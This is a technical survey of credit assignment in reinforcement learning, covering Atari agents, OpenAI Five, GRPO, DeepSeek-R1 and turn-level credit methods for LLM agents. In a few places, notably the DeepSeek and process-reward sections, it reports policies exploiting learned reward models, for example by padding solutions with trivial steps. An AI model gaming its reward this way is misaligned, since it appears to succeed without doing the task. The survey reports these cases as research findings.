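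Later agents needed much less experience. In Bowling, another game with delayed rewards, Agent57 scored 34 after 1 billion frames and 240 after 90 billion. MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), scored 262 after 200 million frames. A 200-fold reduction from Agent57's 78 billion frames would be 390 million, or about two and a half months of play. Synthetic Returns, described earlier, also made learning Skiing much faster, so Agent57 needed 41 years of play partly because of its method, not only because of the delay.

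### Go-Explore and saved states

Atari simulators can save a game at any moment and restore it exactly. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, used this ability in Go-Explore, which first searches for high-scoring sequences of actions:

1. Pick a saved state, favouring those that the search has visited least.
2. Restore the game to that state.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, and save any new kinds of state along with the actions that led to them.

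The search treats two states as the same if they look alike in a coarse version of the screen. If it finds a better route to a state it has already reached, it keeps the better one.

Agents need far less exploration when they can save their progress. Suppose a combination lock requires 20 binary choices and shows after each one whether it was right. An agent that could save its progress would need about 40 single choices to open the lock, while an agent playing randomly from the start each time would need about a million attempts.

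A recorded sequence of actions works only if the game responds the same way each time. Go-Explore's second phase therefore trains a policy on a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous action at random. The agent starts near the end of a recorded run. Once it does about as well as the recording from there, training moves the starting point further back. At each stage the agent can already play the rest of the game, so it doesn't have to learn the whole sequence from a distant reward.

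Go-Explore scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, 6,954 on Pitfall and −3,660 on Skiing, compared with human averages of 4,753, 6,463 and −4,336. Each search run took 2 billion frames, and the second phase used recordings from ten runs and another 10 billion frames, so a finished agent required about 30 billion frames, or 16 years of play. Go-Explore's scores aren't directly comparable with Agent57's, because Ecoffet and colleagues tested their agent with randomly repeated actions, which Agent57's tests didn't include.

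Restoring saved states helped but was not essential. In another version, the agent played its way back to a saved state, with a small reward for reaching each waypoint along the route. This version scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge when given game-specific information, such as which room the agent was in. With similar information and exact restoring, Go-Explore scored 1.7 million.

Exact restoring can also produce misleading successes. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a busy highway. A search that saves its progress after each lucky step could find a route straight through the traffic and prefer it to a longer but safe route over a bridge. No policy could follow the route through traffic reliably, because the traffic is different each time.

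### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five in which each team tries to destroy the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times per second, or about 20,000 times per game. In April 2019 it beat the world champions at a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 characters.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raised the discount factor during training, which extended the agent's look-ahead from 60 seconds of play (450 steps) to 840 seconds (6,300 steps). The result of a 45-minute game has practically no weight in the opening move at the first setting, but keeps about 4% of its full weight at the last.

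To test whether a longer look-ahead helped, the researchers took an agent trained with a look-ahead of 180 seconds and continued its training with different look-aheads. Agents with longer look-aheads won more often against the original, up to the longest tested (between 6 and 12 minutes), though the gains shrank. This is good evidence that the agent could learn from rewards thousands of steps away.

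Most of those rewards, however, were for events during the game rather than its final result. Winning was worth 5 points, while destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6, destroying a tower 2.25 to 4.5, and collecting 1,000 gold 6. Dying subtracted 1 point. All of these except the reward for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes of the game. Berner and colleagues chose the rewards using their knowledge of the game, and report that the extra rewards were important for successful training. Simple scripts also decided which items to buy, a choice whose benefits can take a long time to appear.

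A smaller experiment removed the extra rewards and kept only the reward for winning or losing. With a discount factor of 0.99996, the final result counted for 47% of its full value at the opening move. The agent learned much more slowly, but it consistently beat a scripted opponent. On a skill scale where random play rates 0 and the scripted opponent about 100, the agent reached 155, while the version that beat the world champions reached 254. It seemed to coordinate fights well late in the game but to play less effectively at the beginning, where the delay was longest.

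OpenAI Five also relied heavily on bootstrapping. Its advantage estimates used $\lambda = 0.95$, so each depended mainly on the next 20 steps, and it trained on game segments of at most 256 steps (34 seconds). Information about more distant rewards had to pass through the critic.

The main agent trained for 180 days over ten months. By April 2019 it had completed about 220,000 training iterations, each with 32 updates on batches of roughly one to three million steps. If training used each step about once, the agent played the equivalent of 30,000 to 90,000 years, or several hundred million games.

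### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) describe it as requiring strategies that span thousands of steps. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

AlphaStar began by imitating human games, which was enough to reach the much lower gold level. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes two ways human data continued to guide it after that. A training signal kept its actions close to human ones, and a summary of each human player's first 20 buildings and units was used to indicate which kind of opening the policy should follow. Such help matters most in the opening because there is little fighting to show whether a choice was good.

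*AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that reinforcement learning without human games also produced strong play, but only agents that started from human games reached Grandmaster level. AlphaStar is therefore weaker evidence about credit assignment than its rank suggests, since human players had already worked out many of the decisions with the longest-delayed rewards. Each agent experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days, though these figures are probably for an earlier version than the one that reached Grandmaster.

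### What the successes have in common

The table compares the four systems and the Dota 2 experiment without extra rewards. The delays are approximate.

| System | Steps from decision to payoff | Discount factor | Extra signals or human data | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 on Skiing | Up to 650 at human level | Chosen from 0.99 to 0.9999 | Bonus for unfamiliar situations | 41 years |
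| Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge | Hundreds before the first reward | 0.999 | Saved states and recordings of its own best runs | 16 years |
| OpenAI Five | Up to 20,000 for the result, far fewer for most rewards | 0.998, rising to 0.9998 | Rewards for gold, buildings and survival, with scripted purchases | 30,000 to 90,000 years |
| OpenAI Five, win or loss only | Up to 20,000 | 0.99996 | No extra rewards, but scripted purchases | A smaller run |
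| AlphaStar | Thousands | – | Human games at the start and throughout training | Up to 200 years per agent |

All of these agents learned in simulators that could run many games at once and restart them very easily, so noise could average out over a huge number of games. Only Go-Explore also restarted games from the middle.

Most of the agents also had something to learn from besides the final result. The main exceptions are in Skiing, where a bonus for unfamiliar situations was unnecessary, and in the Dota 2 experiment that rewarded only wins and losses. These two cases are the best evidence that an agent can learn from a single late reward. The delay in Skiing was probably only hundreds of steps. It was up to 20,000 steps in Dota 2, but that agent remained far below champion level.

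More recent work has changed how agents get their experience more than it has lengthened the delays they can handle. Dreamer 4, for example, learned from recorded human play instead of playing Minecraft itself, but it still needed intermediate rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar as a milestone. Language agents now complete long tasks, but this is a different kind of evidence because their models start with extensive knowledge from human text.

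### Steps and clock time

The length of a delay in steps can be very different from its length in hours. A chess game usually lasts about 80 moves and a Dota 2 game lasts 20,000 steps, but a slow chess game can take longer to play. A manager who makes one decision a week and sees the result after a year faces a delay of only 52 steps. The number of steps affects how much noise and how many other choices come between an action and its reward, while the clock time limits how often the agent can try again.

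Clock time was already a problem in Dota 2. The training games ran at about half speed, so one could take two hours. Waiting for complete games played by the latest policy would have allowed only one update every two hours, or 2,160 in 180 days. OpenAI Five made about 7 million. Early in the project, the system used games only after they finished. By then the policy had gone through thousands of updates, and the old data were often useless or harmful. The final system sent data for training about once a minute, long before the outcome of the game was known.

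Six-month episodes would make this problem much worse. In ten years, an agent could complete only 20 rounds of acting, observing the final result and updating its policy. Running many copies at once would provide more episodes per round, so the 1,600 episodes needed for the early-choice problem, for example, could all finish in six months. But it would not provide more rounds, and an agent often has to learn one skill before it can discover the next. The agent could update its policy during an episode, as OpenAI Five did, but only by relying on intermediate rewards or on a critic trained on few final results.

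## How do language models learn from a single reward at the end?

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the state as the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action as the next token, and the reward as zero until the last token. A solution of 12,000 tokens is then an episode of 12,000 steps with one reward at the end. That is more than half the number of steps in a Dota 2 game, yet a language model can learn from such rewards in about ten thousand updates, while OpenAI Five made about seven million.

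### Comparing answers to the same question

Outcome-only reinforcement learning judges nothing but the final result. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm for it, works as follows:

1. The model writes several different answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
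4. Every token in an answer gets the resulting number as its advantage. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$, so each correct answer gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The rarer result always gets the value with the larger magnitude: a single correct answer among the eight gets +2.65, and a single wrong one gets −2.65.

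If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

The group's mean reward estimates the value of the question under the current policy, so GRPO doesn't need a critic. To keep one batch from changing the model too much, the algorithm also limits how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability, and it often adds a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model.

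Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences when rewards are graded. Two answers with rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 get advantages of +1 and −1, but so do two answers with rewards of 0.51 and 0.49. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a research agent on scores from another model, which vary slightly when it grades the same answer again. They skip the division and subtract the average of the *other* answers' rewards from each answer's reward. This gives the first pair advantages of ±0.50 and the second pair ±0.02.

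### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train an experimental model, R1-Zero. The model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without training on worked solutions in between. One reward came from a program that checked its maths answers against reference answers and ran its code on test cases. A second reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning separate from its answer, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because it had found that a policy can learn to exploit them.

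For each update, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question, accuracy reached 86.7%.

The answers also got longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates, then doubled the limit, and both length and accuracy jumped. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and a new version in May 2025 used about 23,000, according to Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

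DeepSeek-R1 is a less pure example of learning from a single final reward, because its training alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation of selected examples, partly to make its reasoning readable. It scored 79.8% on AIME. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long, and it reported no large improvement over its previous model on those tasks.

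The basic method has changed little since then. *From Reasoning to Agentic* counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language models from January 2024 to July 2026, but Tai and colleagues still train their October 2026 agent by giving every token in an episode the same advantage. The tasks have changed more. Researchers now train agents to search the web, run code and use other tools, and often have a second model grade the result.

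Developers have also used far more computation for reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated in November 2025 that this computation had grown about a millionfold but had started so small that the total cost of training a model had at most doubled. From OpenAI's published curves for its o1 and o3 models, he calculated that raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, while letting a trained model write about 100 times as much gives the same improvement. Ord expected further growth to become expensive after another factor of 10 or 100. Models have kept improving quickly since, but his forecast is hard to check because developers rarely publish how much computation they use for reinforcement learning.

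### Why equal credit works

If a solution contains a mistake and then corrects it, GRPO reinforces both the mistake and the correction. Updates to irrelevant tokens tend to cancel out over many answers, but they did so very slowly in the early-choice problem.

Unlike that problem, an answer that earns 0 or 1 at the end has no random rewards along the way, so the variance of its return is at most 1/4 at any length. Suppose that solving a problem with algebra instead of geometry raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 30%. By the two-standard-error test used earlier, detecting the difference takes about 150 answers of each kind, whether they are 100 tokens long or 100,000. Longer answers still make the update noisier, because they contain more choices and each choice adds its own random term.

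Tokens with the same advantage can still get different updates. The gradient on a token's raw score (its logit) is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets a fiftieth of the gradient of a token with a probability of 0.5. Much of any text is predictable, so most of the update comes from tokens where the model could easily have written something else.

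DeepSeek's experiments also support waiting for the outcome. On maths problems, PPO with a critic did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$, but nearly matched it at $\lambda = 1$, where the trace does not fade.

### How much can one bit teach?

A reward that is either 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing text and gets a correction at every token. Ord estimates that each correction carries up to 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of pretraining. Reinforcement learning on answers of more than 10,000 tokens provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

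For long agentic tasks, Ord gives a rougher estimate of the ceiling, below one bit per million tokens. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, let o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites. That total includes text the model read, and Ord guesses that the model wrote about a million tokens.

By these estimates, R1-Zero received at most one bit of information about correctness from each of the 5.3 million answers it wrote, or 0.67 megabytes in total. DeepSeek pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at 3 bits each provide about 8 million times as much information.

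The reward carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of $p$, it carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A model that almost always fails learns little from failing again. If the question has only one correct answer and training shows it to the model, the model gains $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is more when success is rarer. The last column of the table gives the share of GRPO groups of 16 in which every answer gets the same reward, so the update is zero.

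| Success rate | Bits from a right-or-wrong reward | Bits from seeing the answer | Groups of 16 with no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 | 98% |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 | 99.98% |

If each tenfold increase in the success rate takes similar effort, a model that starts near zero has to make most of its progress while successes are rare and the reward is least informative. In a word-categorization task from *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), for example, a model rewarded only for exact matches still earned almost nothing after 100,000 episodes. With a graded reward for answers close in meaning, its average reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5.

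R1-Zero could improve from so few bits because they were about whether its answers were correct. Text prediction rewards a model for getting every word right, including many that don't affect whether a solution works, while the reward for a correct answer measures only success. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about worked solutions. A model that imitates a solution gets no indication of which features matter, so it has to learn them all. With rewards, the features that help correlate with success across many attempts, and the rest average out.

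Morris and colleagues tested this by limiting how much a model could change. They froze a model with 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 new ones, which take up 208 bits. With GRPO, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%. With 120 new parameters, GRPO reached 95% and imitation reached 84%.

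Some of the gain on GSM8K may have come from learning what form of answer the test expected, because the same model scored 88% without this training under a different set-up. The results on harder problems are more convincing. The average score on six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training adjusted 13 numbers, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion of the model's parameters.

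So most of the improvement required very little new information, and Ord's ceiling hardly mattered. But these were all maths tasks, the effect was strongest in Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues note that these models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The comparison with imitation might also change if the model imitated its own successful answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of tiny update to calculate guarantees about performance on new questions, which is possible because an update of only a few bits can't store many answers.

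Pretraining is also a large part of why language models can learn from a single reward at the end. DeepSeek says its base model had seen a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The model began with a 15.6% success rate on AIME. If it had had the same chance of success on every training question, 93% of groups of 16 answers would have contained at least one correct answer. Agents that learn Atari games from scratch don't have this head start, which helps explain why some needed decades of play.

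Ord anticipated part of this reply. He notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn, and that some information is much more useful than the rest. The exact wording of a hasty online comment, for instance, is of little use. He adds that graded rewards could provide more than one bit, though probably only a few useful ones. The two positions are compatible because a few useful bits can greatly improve a skill the model already has in some form, but learning a language from scratch this way would be very slow.

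### What goes wrong in longer episodes

An agent that uses tools works in *turns*, in each of which it writes some text, usually including a tool call, and reads the result. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, episodes now run to between 10 and more than 100 turns and often to between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens. Equal credit becomes less informative at this length. If a wrong tool call on turn 3 ruins the episode, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty. (Later methods try to give each turn its own credit.)

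Agents in long episodes can also become repetitive. Tai and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web and examining images, with up to 75 turns per episode. During training, the *entropy* of its policy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell sharply while its reward stopped rising. The agent kept following nearly identical lines of search. An early choice of what to look up can determine the whole episode, so a small loss of variety in each decision becomes a large one over 75 turns.

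To fix the collapse, they returned to a version of the model from before it and continued training with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for varied choices. The model then did better on held-out questions than it had in the original run. They also deducted reward for repeated searches and, in failed episodes, for repeated stock phrases.

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, cite earlier experiments in which longer episodes brought more variable rewards and sudden spikes in the gradient. They study a different problem, in which an episode hits a length limit before the agent can answer. They trained a search agent with a context (the text it can take into account at once) of either 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. With the smaller limit, reward and entropy fell almost to zero during training, and the agent's searches became short and incomplete. With that limit, 67% of episodes ended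 in a valid answer, compared with 99.9% with the larger one.

The agent with the smaller limit scored 22.8% on XBench, a test of web research, while the one with the larger limit scored 59.8%. Before this training, the model scored 51.1%, so training with the smaller limit may have made it worse, though the limit could also have lowered its score by restricting it during the test.

When the agent had a larger context of 128,000 tokens but kept every search result in it, its reward hardly rose during training and it scored 49.6%. The successful version kept all of the agent's reasoning but only the five most recent tool results.

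### Starting short and lengthening

A weak agent makes poor use of a long episode. Throughout Tai and colleagues' training run, failed episodes used more tool calls on average than successful ones, and collecting the 512 episodes for a single training step took up to 36 minutes. Many researchers therefore start with a low limit on episode length and raise it as the agent improves.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers by writing code and running experiments. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which would allow at most two rounds of acting and updating per day, so they stopped attempts after 2 hours in the first stage of reinforcement learning, 4 in the second and 6 in the third. A judge model then scored the code written so far against a detailed list of criteria, so unfinished work could still earn some reward.

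The agent's score on PaperBench, a test of this task, rose from 55.9% before reinforcement learning to 57.3%, 58.7% and 62.6% after the three stages. Each stage added training as well as a longer time limit, so these scores don't show how much the longer limits helped. Imitating recorded attempts by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had produced a much larger gain before reinforcement learning began, from 38.6% to 55.9%.

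The reinforcement learning had smaller effects on other tasks. Success rose from 60.8% to 62.8% on a set of software bugs, and from 7 to 8 out of 48 on a set of command-line tasks. This fits Ord's guess that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the tasks they practise but helps little with others, but the evidence is weak because the improvement on the practised task was also modest.

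As Tai and colleagues raised the episode limit from 25 turns to 50 and then 75, performance on held-out questions improved. A run that started with a limit of 75 performed about as well early on as with 25, then declined. But that run also had guidance from a teacher model, which the main run used only for the first five steps. A 25-turn run that kept the teacher for ten steps declined too, so the long episodes may not have caused the decline.

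Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) make a better comparison in *Elastic Horizon*, where they trained separate agents with fixed limits of 10 to 80 turns. On AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps, a 7-billion-parameter model solved about 17% of tasks at 10 turns and 60% at 30, counting the best of eight attempts. Limits between 30 and 60 turns gave similar results. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, results levelled off between 20 and 50 turns. Higher limits used more computation without improving performance.

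Their method adjusts the turn limit automatically. It takes the 90th percentile of the lengths of recent successful episodes, adds 10 turns to get a target, and moves the current limit a tenth of the way toward it. If the limit is 15 and nine in ten successes take 12 turns or fewer, the target is 22 and the new limit is 15.7. The limit falls when the target is below it. The table compares average success rates after training with GRPO, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The staged schedule comes from *Thinking vs. Doing*.

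| Limit on turns | AppWorld, 7 billion | AppWorld, 14 billion | BFCL, 7 billion | BFCL, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Always 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Rising in stages from 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Rising steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

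The steady schedule beat both fixed limits in every column, though sometimes by less than two points. The staged schedule did worse than a fixed limit in two of the four columns. How the limit rises therefore matters, and starting with a short limit does not guarantee better results. Elastic Horizon did best in every column and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step on AppWorld.

The levelling-off may reflect the agents' abilities more than the tasks' requirements, and Zhang and colleagues expect the useful turn limit to shift as agents improve. Their method also learns only from successes within the current limit. If an agent solves easy tasks in 10 turns but hard ones need 40, the limit settles near 20 and the agent never finishes a hard task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single limit for all tasks can leave hard ones with too few turns.

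Training schedules that lengthen episodes over time resemble OpenAI Five's rising discount factor because both let the agent learn from early consequences before later ones. These schedules require short episodes to earn some reward, through either easier questions or partial credit for unfinished work, and a month-long project judged only at the end provides neither.

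## Does dividing the final reward among steps help language models?

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, even when a few steps decided the result. Researchers have tried many ways to divide the credit more accurately, and some beat equal credit by a wide margin in published tests. However, a poor division can do worse than equal credit.

### Scoring each step of a solution

A *process reward* is a reward for an intermediate step, such as one line of a calculation. A *process reward model* is a second model trained to give these rewards. Training it takes many examples of steps labeled good or bad, and human labels are expensive. Math-Shepherd, an early method covered in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, creates the labels automatically. A language model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the step counts as correct if enough of these attempts reach the right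 answer.

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and gave them up. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into small steps, and it is hard to tell whether a given step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. The policy also learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining that model would have taken more computation and complicated the training. DeepSeek found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were small compared with the extra computation. The team said its failures don't show that the approach can't work.

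Some of the exploitation comes from how training combines the scores. Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, where the low score marks a mistake that makes the answer wrong. The scores add up to 1.9. If the model adds two trivial but correct steps worth 0.9 each, the total rises to 3.7, but the answer is still wrong. The PURE method uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum, so the result stays at 0.1 however many trivial steps the model adds. The model can still exploit a step that the reward model scores wrongly.

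### Restarting from the middle of an answer

PPO already divides credit among tokens, because its critic estimates the expected reward at each point in the answer. The VinePPO paper tested such critics on reasoning tasks and found that their estimates were often poor. The critics barely beat a random baseline at comparing alternative next steps. This fits DeepSeek's experience that PPO came close to GRPO only at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic's errors no longer bias the updates.

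VinePPO replaces the critic with fresh attempts. It takes an answer that the model has written, goes back to an intermediate point, and has the model finish the answer $K$ times from there. The average reward of these continuations estimates the value of that point:

$$V(s_t) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

If 2 of 10 continuations succeed from just before a step and 7 of 10 succeed from just after it, the step seems to have raised the chance of success by 0.5. The standard error of that difference is about 0.19, so ten continuations are enough to spot a decisive step but not a slightly helpful one.

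VinePPO beat PPO and other methods on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it has to generate extra text. Sampling ten continuations from each of 20 restart points in an answer produces 200 continuations, or roughly as much text as 100 complete answers. GRPO could use the same computation to sample more answers, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* finds no paper that systematically tests which use of a fixed amount of computation is better. It guesses that more answers may be better for short reasoning tasks, while finer credit is probably worth the extra computation in long agent tasks.

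### Why one average is not enough for agents

At every turn, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the final reward. *From Outcomes to Actions* explains why this works less well over many turns. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly half the time overall, but only 10% of the time after a failed search. The expected reward after a failed search is then 0.1, but GRPO still subtracts 0.5.

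The noise in an update is roughly proportional to the average squared gap between the reward and the baseline subtracted from it. After the failed search, the squared gap averages 0.09 with a baseline of 0.1, 0.10 with no baseline, and 0.25 with GRPO's average of 0.5 as the baseline, so at this turn GRPO's average adds more noise than using no baseline. In an experiment with a search agent, the mismatch between the fixed average and the expected reward at each turn could become much larger as the turn limit rose.

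Better credit for a turn therefore requires an estimate of how well the agent was doing at that turn. This is harder to get than in mathematics, where a line of algebra is right or wrong as soon as the model writes it, because whether a search was a good idea depends on what it returns. The environment can also be slow to restart, or impossible to restart in exactly the same state.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* covers 69 papers, 46 of them on single agents or teams of agents. The methods in those 46 papers assign credit to a turn mainly by comparing episodes that pass through the same state, training a critic, measuring progress, judging the turn after the episode ends, or rerunning the episode from an earlier point.

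### Comparing turns taken in the same state

GiGPO starts with GRPO's comparison between whole attempts. It then finds states that occur in more than one attempt and compares the outcomes of the different actions taken there. Suppose four attempts at a household task reach the same kitchen. In two of them the agent opens the fridge and later succeeds, and in the other two it opens a drawer and later fails. GiGPO adds a positive adjustment to the attempt's own advantage for opening the fridge and a negative one for opening the drawer. The method needs no critic and no extra attempts.

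GiGPO clearly beat GRPO on the household and shopping tasks in the HiMAC experiments. Those tasks suit GiGPO because agents often see exactly the same screen or description again.

Results on search tasks are less favourable. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent searches a fixed collection of documents to answer multi-step questions. GiGPO beat GRPO by 4.9 points with a 32-billion-parameter model but trailed it by 1.6 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. They also trained a small Gemma model for GAIA, a test of research questions on the open web. The model scored 13.3% after training with GiGPO, below both the 34.3% it scored with GRPO and the 23.4% it scored before training.

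### Critics and measures of progress

A critic can score steps without restarting the environment. VinePPO's approach would need a fresh browser or code environment at every restart point, and setting one up can take seconds or minutes. AgentPRM instead uses temporal-difference learning to train a critic that scores whole turns. On tool use, coding and web navigation, this took about an eighth as much data as training a process reward model from restarts. The comparison shows that a critic is a more efficient way to get step scores, but it doesn't show that those scores are better than equal credit.

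SWEET-RL gives the critic information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer and the rest of the episode. The critic can then identify turns that brought the agent closer to the answer, even if nothing visible to the agent showed this. The agent learns to act only on what it can see, so it doesn't need the extra information after training.

SPA-RL applies RUDDER's idea to language agents. A small network estimates the agent's progress, and each turn's credit is the increase in that estimate. The network adds very little computation, but it has to learn from final rewards what counts as progress. SCRIBE matches each action to a library of common subtasks that its designers describe in advance, such as writing and testing code, and gives credit according to how well the action does that subtask. This method can work before the agent has had many successes, but only if the library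 contains the subtasks that matter.

IGPO measures progress by the logarithm of the estimated chance of success. A turn that raises the chance from 1% to 10% gets as much credit as one that raises it from 10% to 100%. Early discoveries therefore get more credit than they would if IGPO used the plain increase in probability. However, small errors in the estimate also change the credit more when the chance is low.

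An agent may not need a separate score for every turn. CARL trains only on the turns where the policy was most uncertain, assuming these are the important decisions. In its tests, it matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates. Uncertainty is only a rough guide to importance, because a model can be confidently wrong at a decisive moment. CARL also doesn't reduce the number of episodes by as much as the number of updates, and running episodes can take up a large part of training.

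### Judging turns in hindsight

After an episode ends, a language model can read all of it and judge which turns mattered. HCAPO has a model write alternative continuations for each turn, given what actually happened. C3 replaces a turn with a default action and has a model estimate how the episode would have ended. Neither method needs to rerun the environment, but the accuracy of the credit depends on how well the model predicts what would have happened.

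Knowing the outcome can also distort the judgement of each step. A search that finds nothing may look like a mistake afterwards, even if it was the best choice given what the agent knew. If training penalises such searches, the agent learns to gather less information.

Hindsight Policy Optimization, the method in *From Outcomes to Actions*, doesn't need a judge. It collects turns from successful episodes and compares them with the turns the policy takes in general. Two search queries can mean the same thing in different words, so the method first converts each turn and its context into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. It then looks for a score $v$ that is as high as possible for turns from successes, relative to turns in general:

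$$\sup_{\|v\|_L \le 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{successes}}\,[v(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{policy}}\,[v(z)]\Big)$$

The condition $\|v\|_L \le 1$ means the scores of two turns can't differ by more than the distance between the points that represent them, so turns with similar meanings get similar scores. This lets the method pool evidence across different wordings and keeps the noise within a fixed limit. Training adds each turn's score to the usual credit for the whole episode.

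In experiments on several long tasks, the method made training less noisy and more stable. The scores were enough to train an agent even without the outcome reward, though calculating them still requires successful episodes. Because the scores measure association with success, they may credit the wrong step. For example, an agent that has found the right document will usually go on to write up its answer, so writing up will be common in successful episodes and may get credit that belongs to the search.

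### Letting the agent cite its own important turns

Self-Credit, a method from Yin and colleagues, combines the agent's own judgement with a comparison between attempts. When its context fills up, the agent writes a summary that replaces the earlier text and cites the turns that contained important evidence. These citations serve as a first guess about which turns deserve credit.

An agent rewarded for its citations could cite everything, so Self-Credit compares the agent's citations with those from other attempts at the same question. Two searches count as the same turn if they return mostly the same documents.

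- In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets extra credit. The bonus is larger if at least two successes and no failures cite the same turn, and disappears if a failure cites it too.
- In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failures and no successes cite it.

Turns that the agent doesn't cite keep the same credit as in GRPO. In a successful attempt, the summaries and final answer count as cited even if the agent doesn't cite them. The table gives scores on BrowseComp-Plus, including those for versions of Self-Credit with parts removed or replaced. SUPO and ECHO are earlier methods that also shorten the agent's history as it works.

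| Method | 32 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| SUPO (summaries, equal credit) | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| ECHO (credit for selected turns in successes) | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% |
| Without comparing attempts | 41.0% | 28.9% |
| Without penalties for repeated failures | 34.9% | 26.5% |
| Applied to all turns instead of cited ones | 42.2% | 27.7% |
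| Applied to randomly chosen turns | 38.6% | 32.5% |

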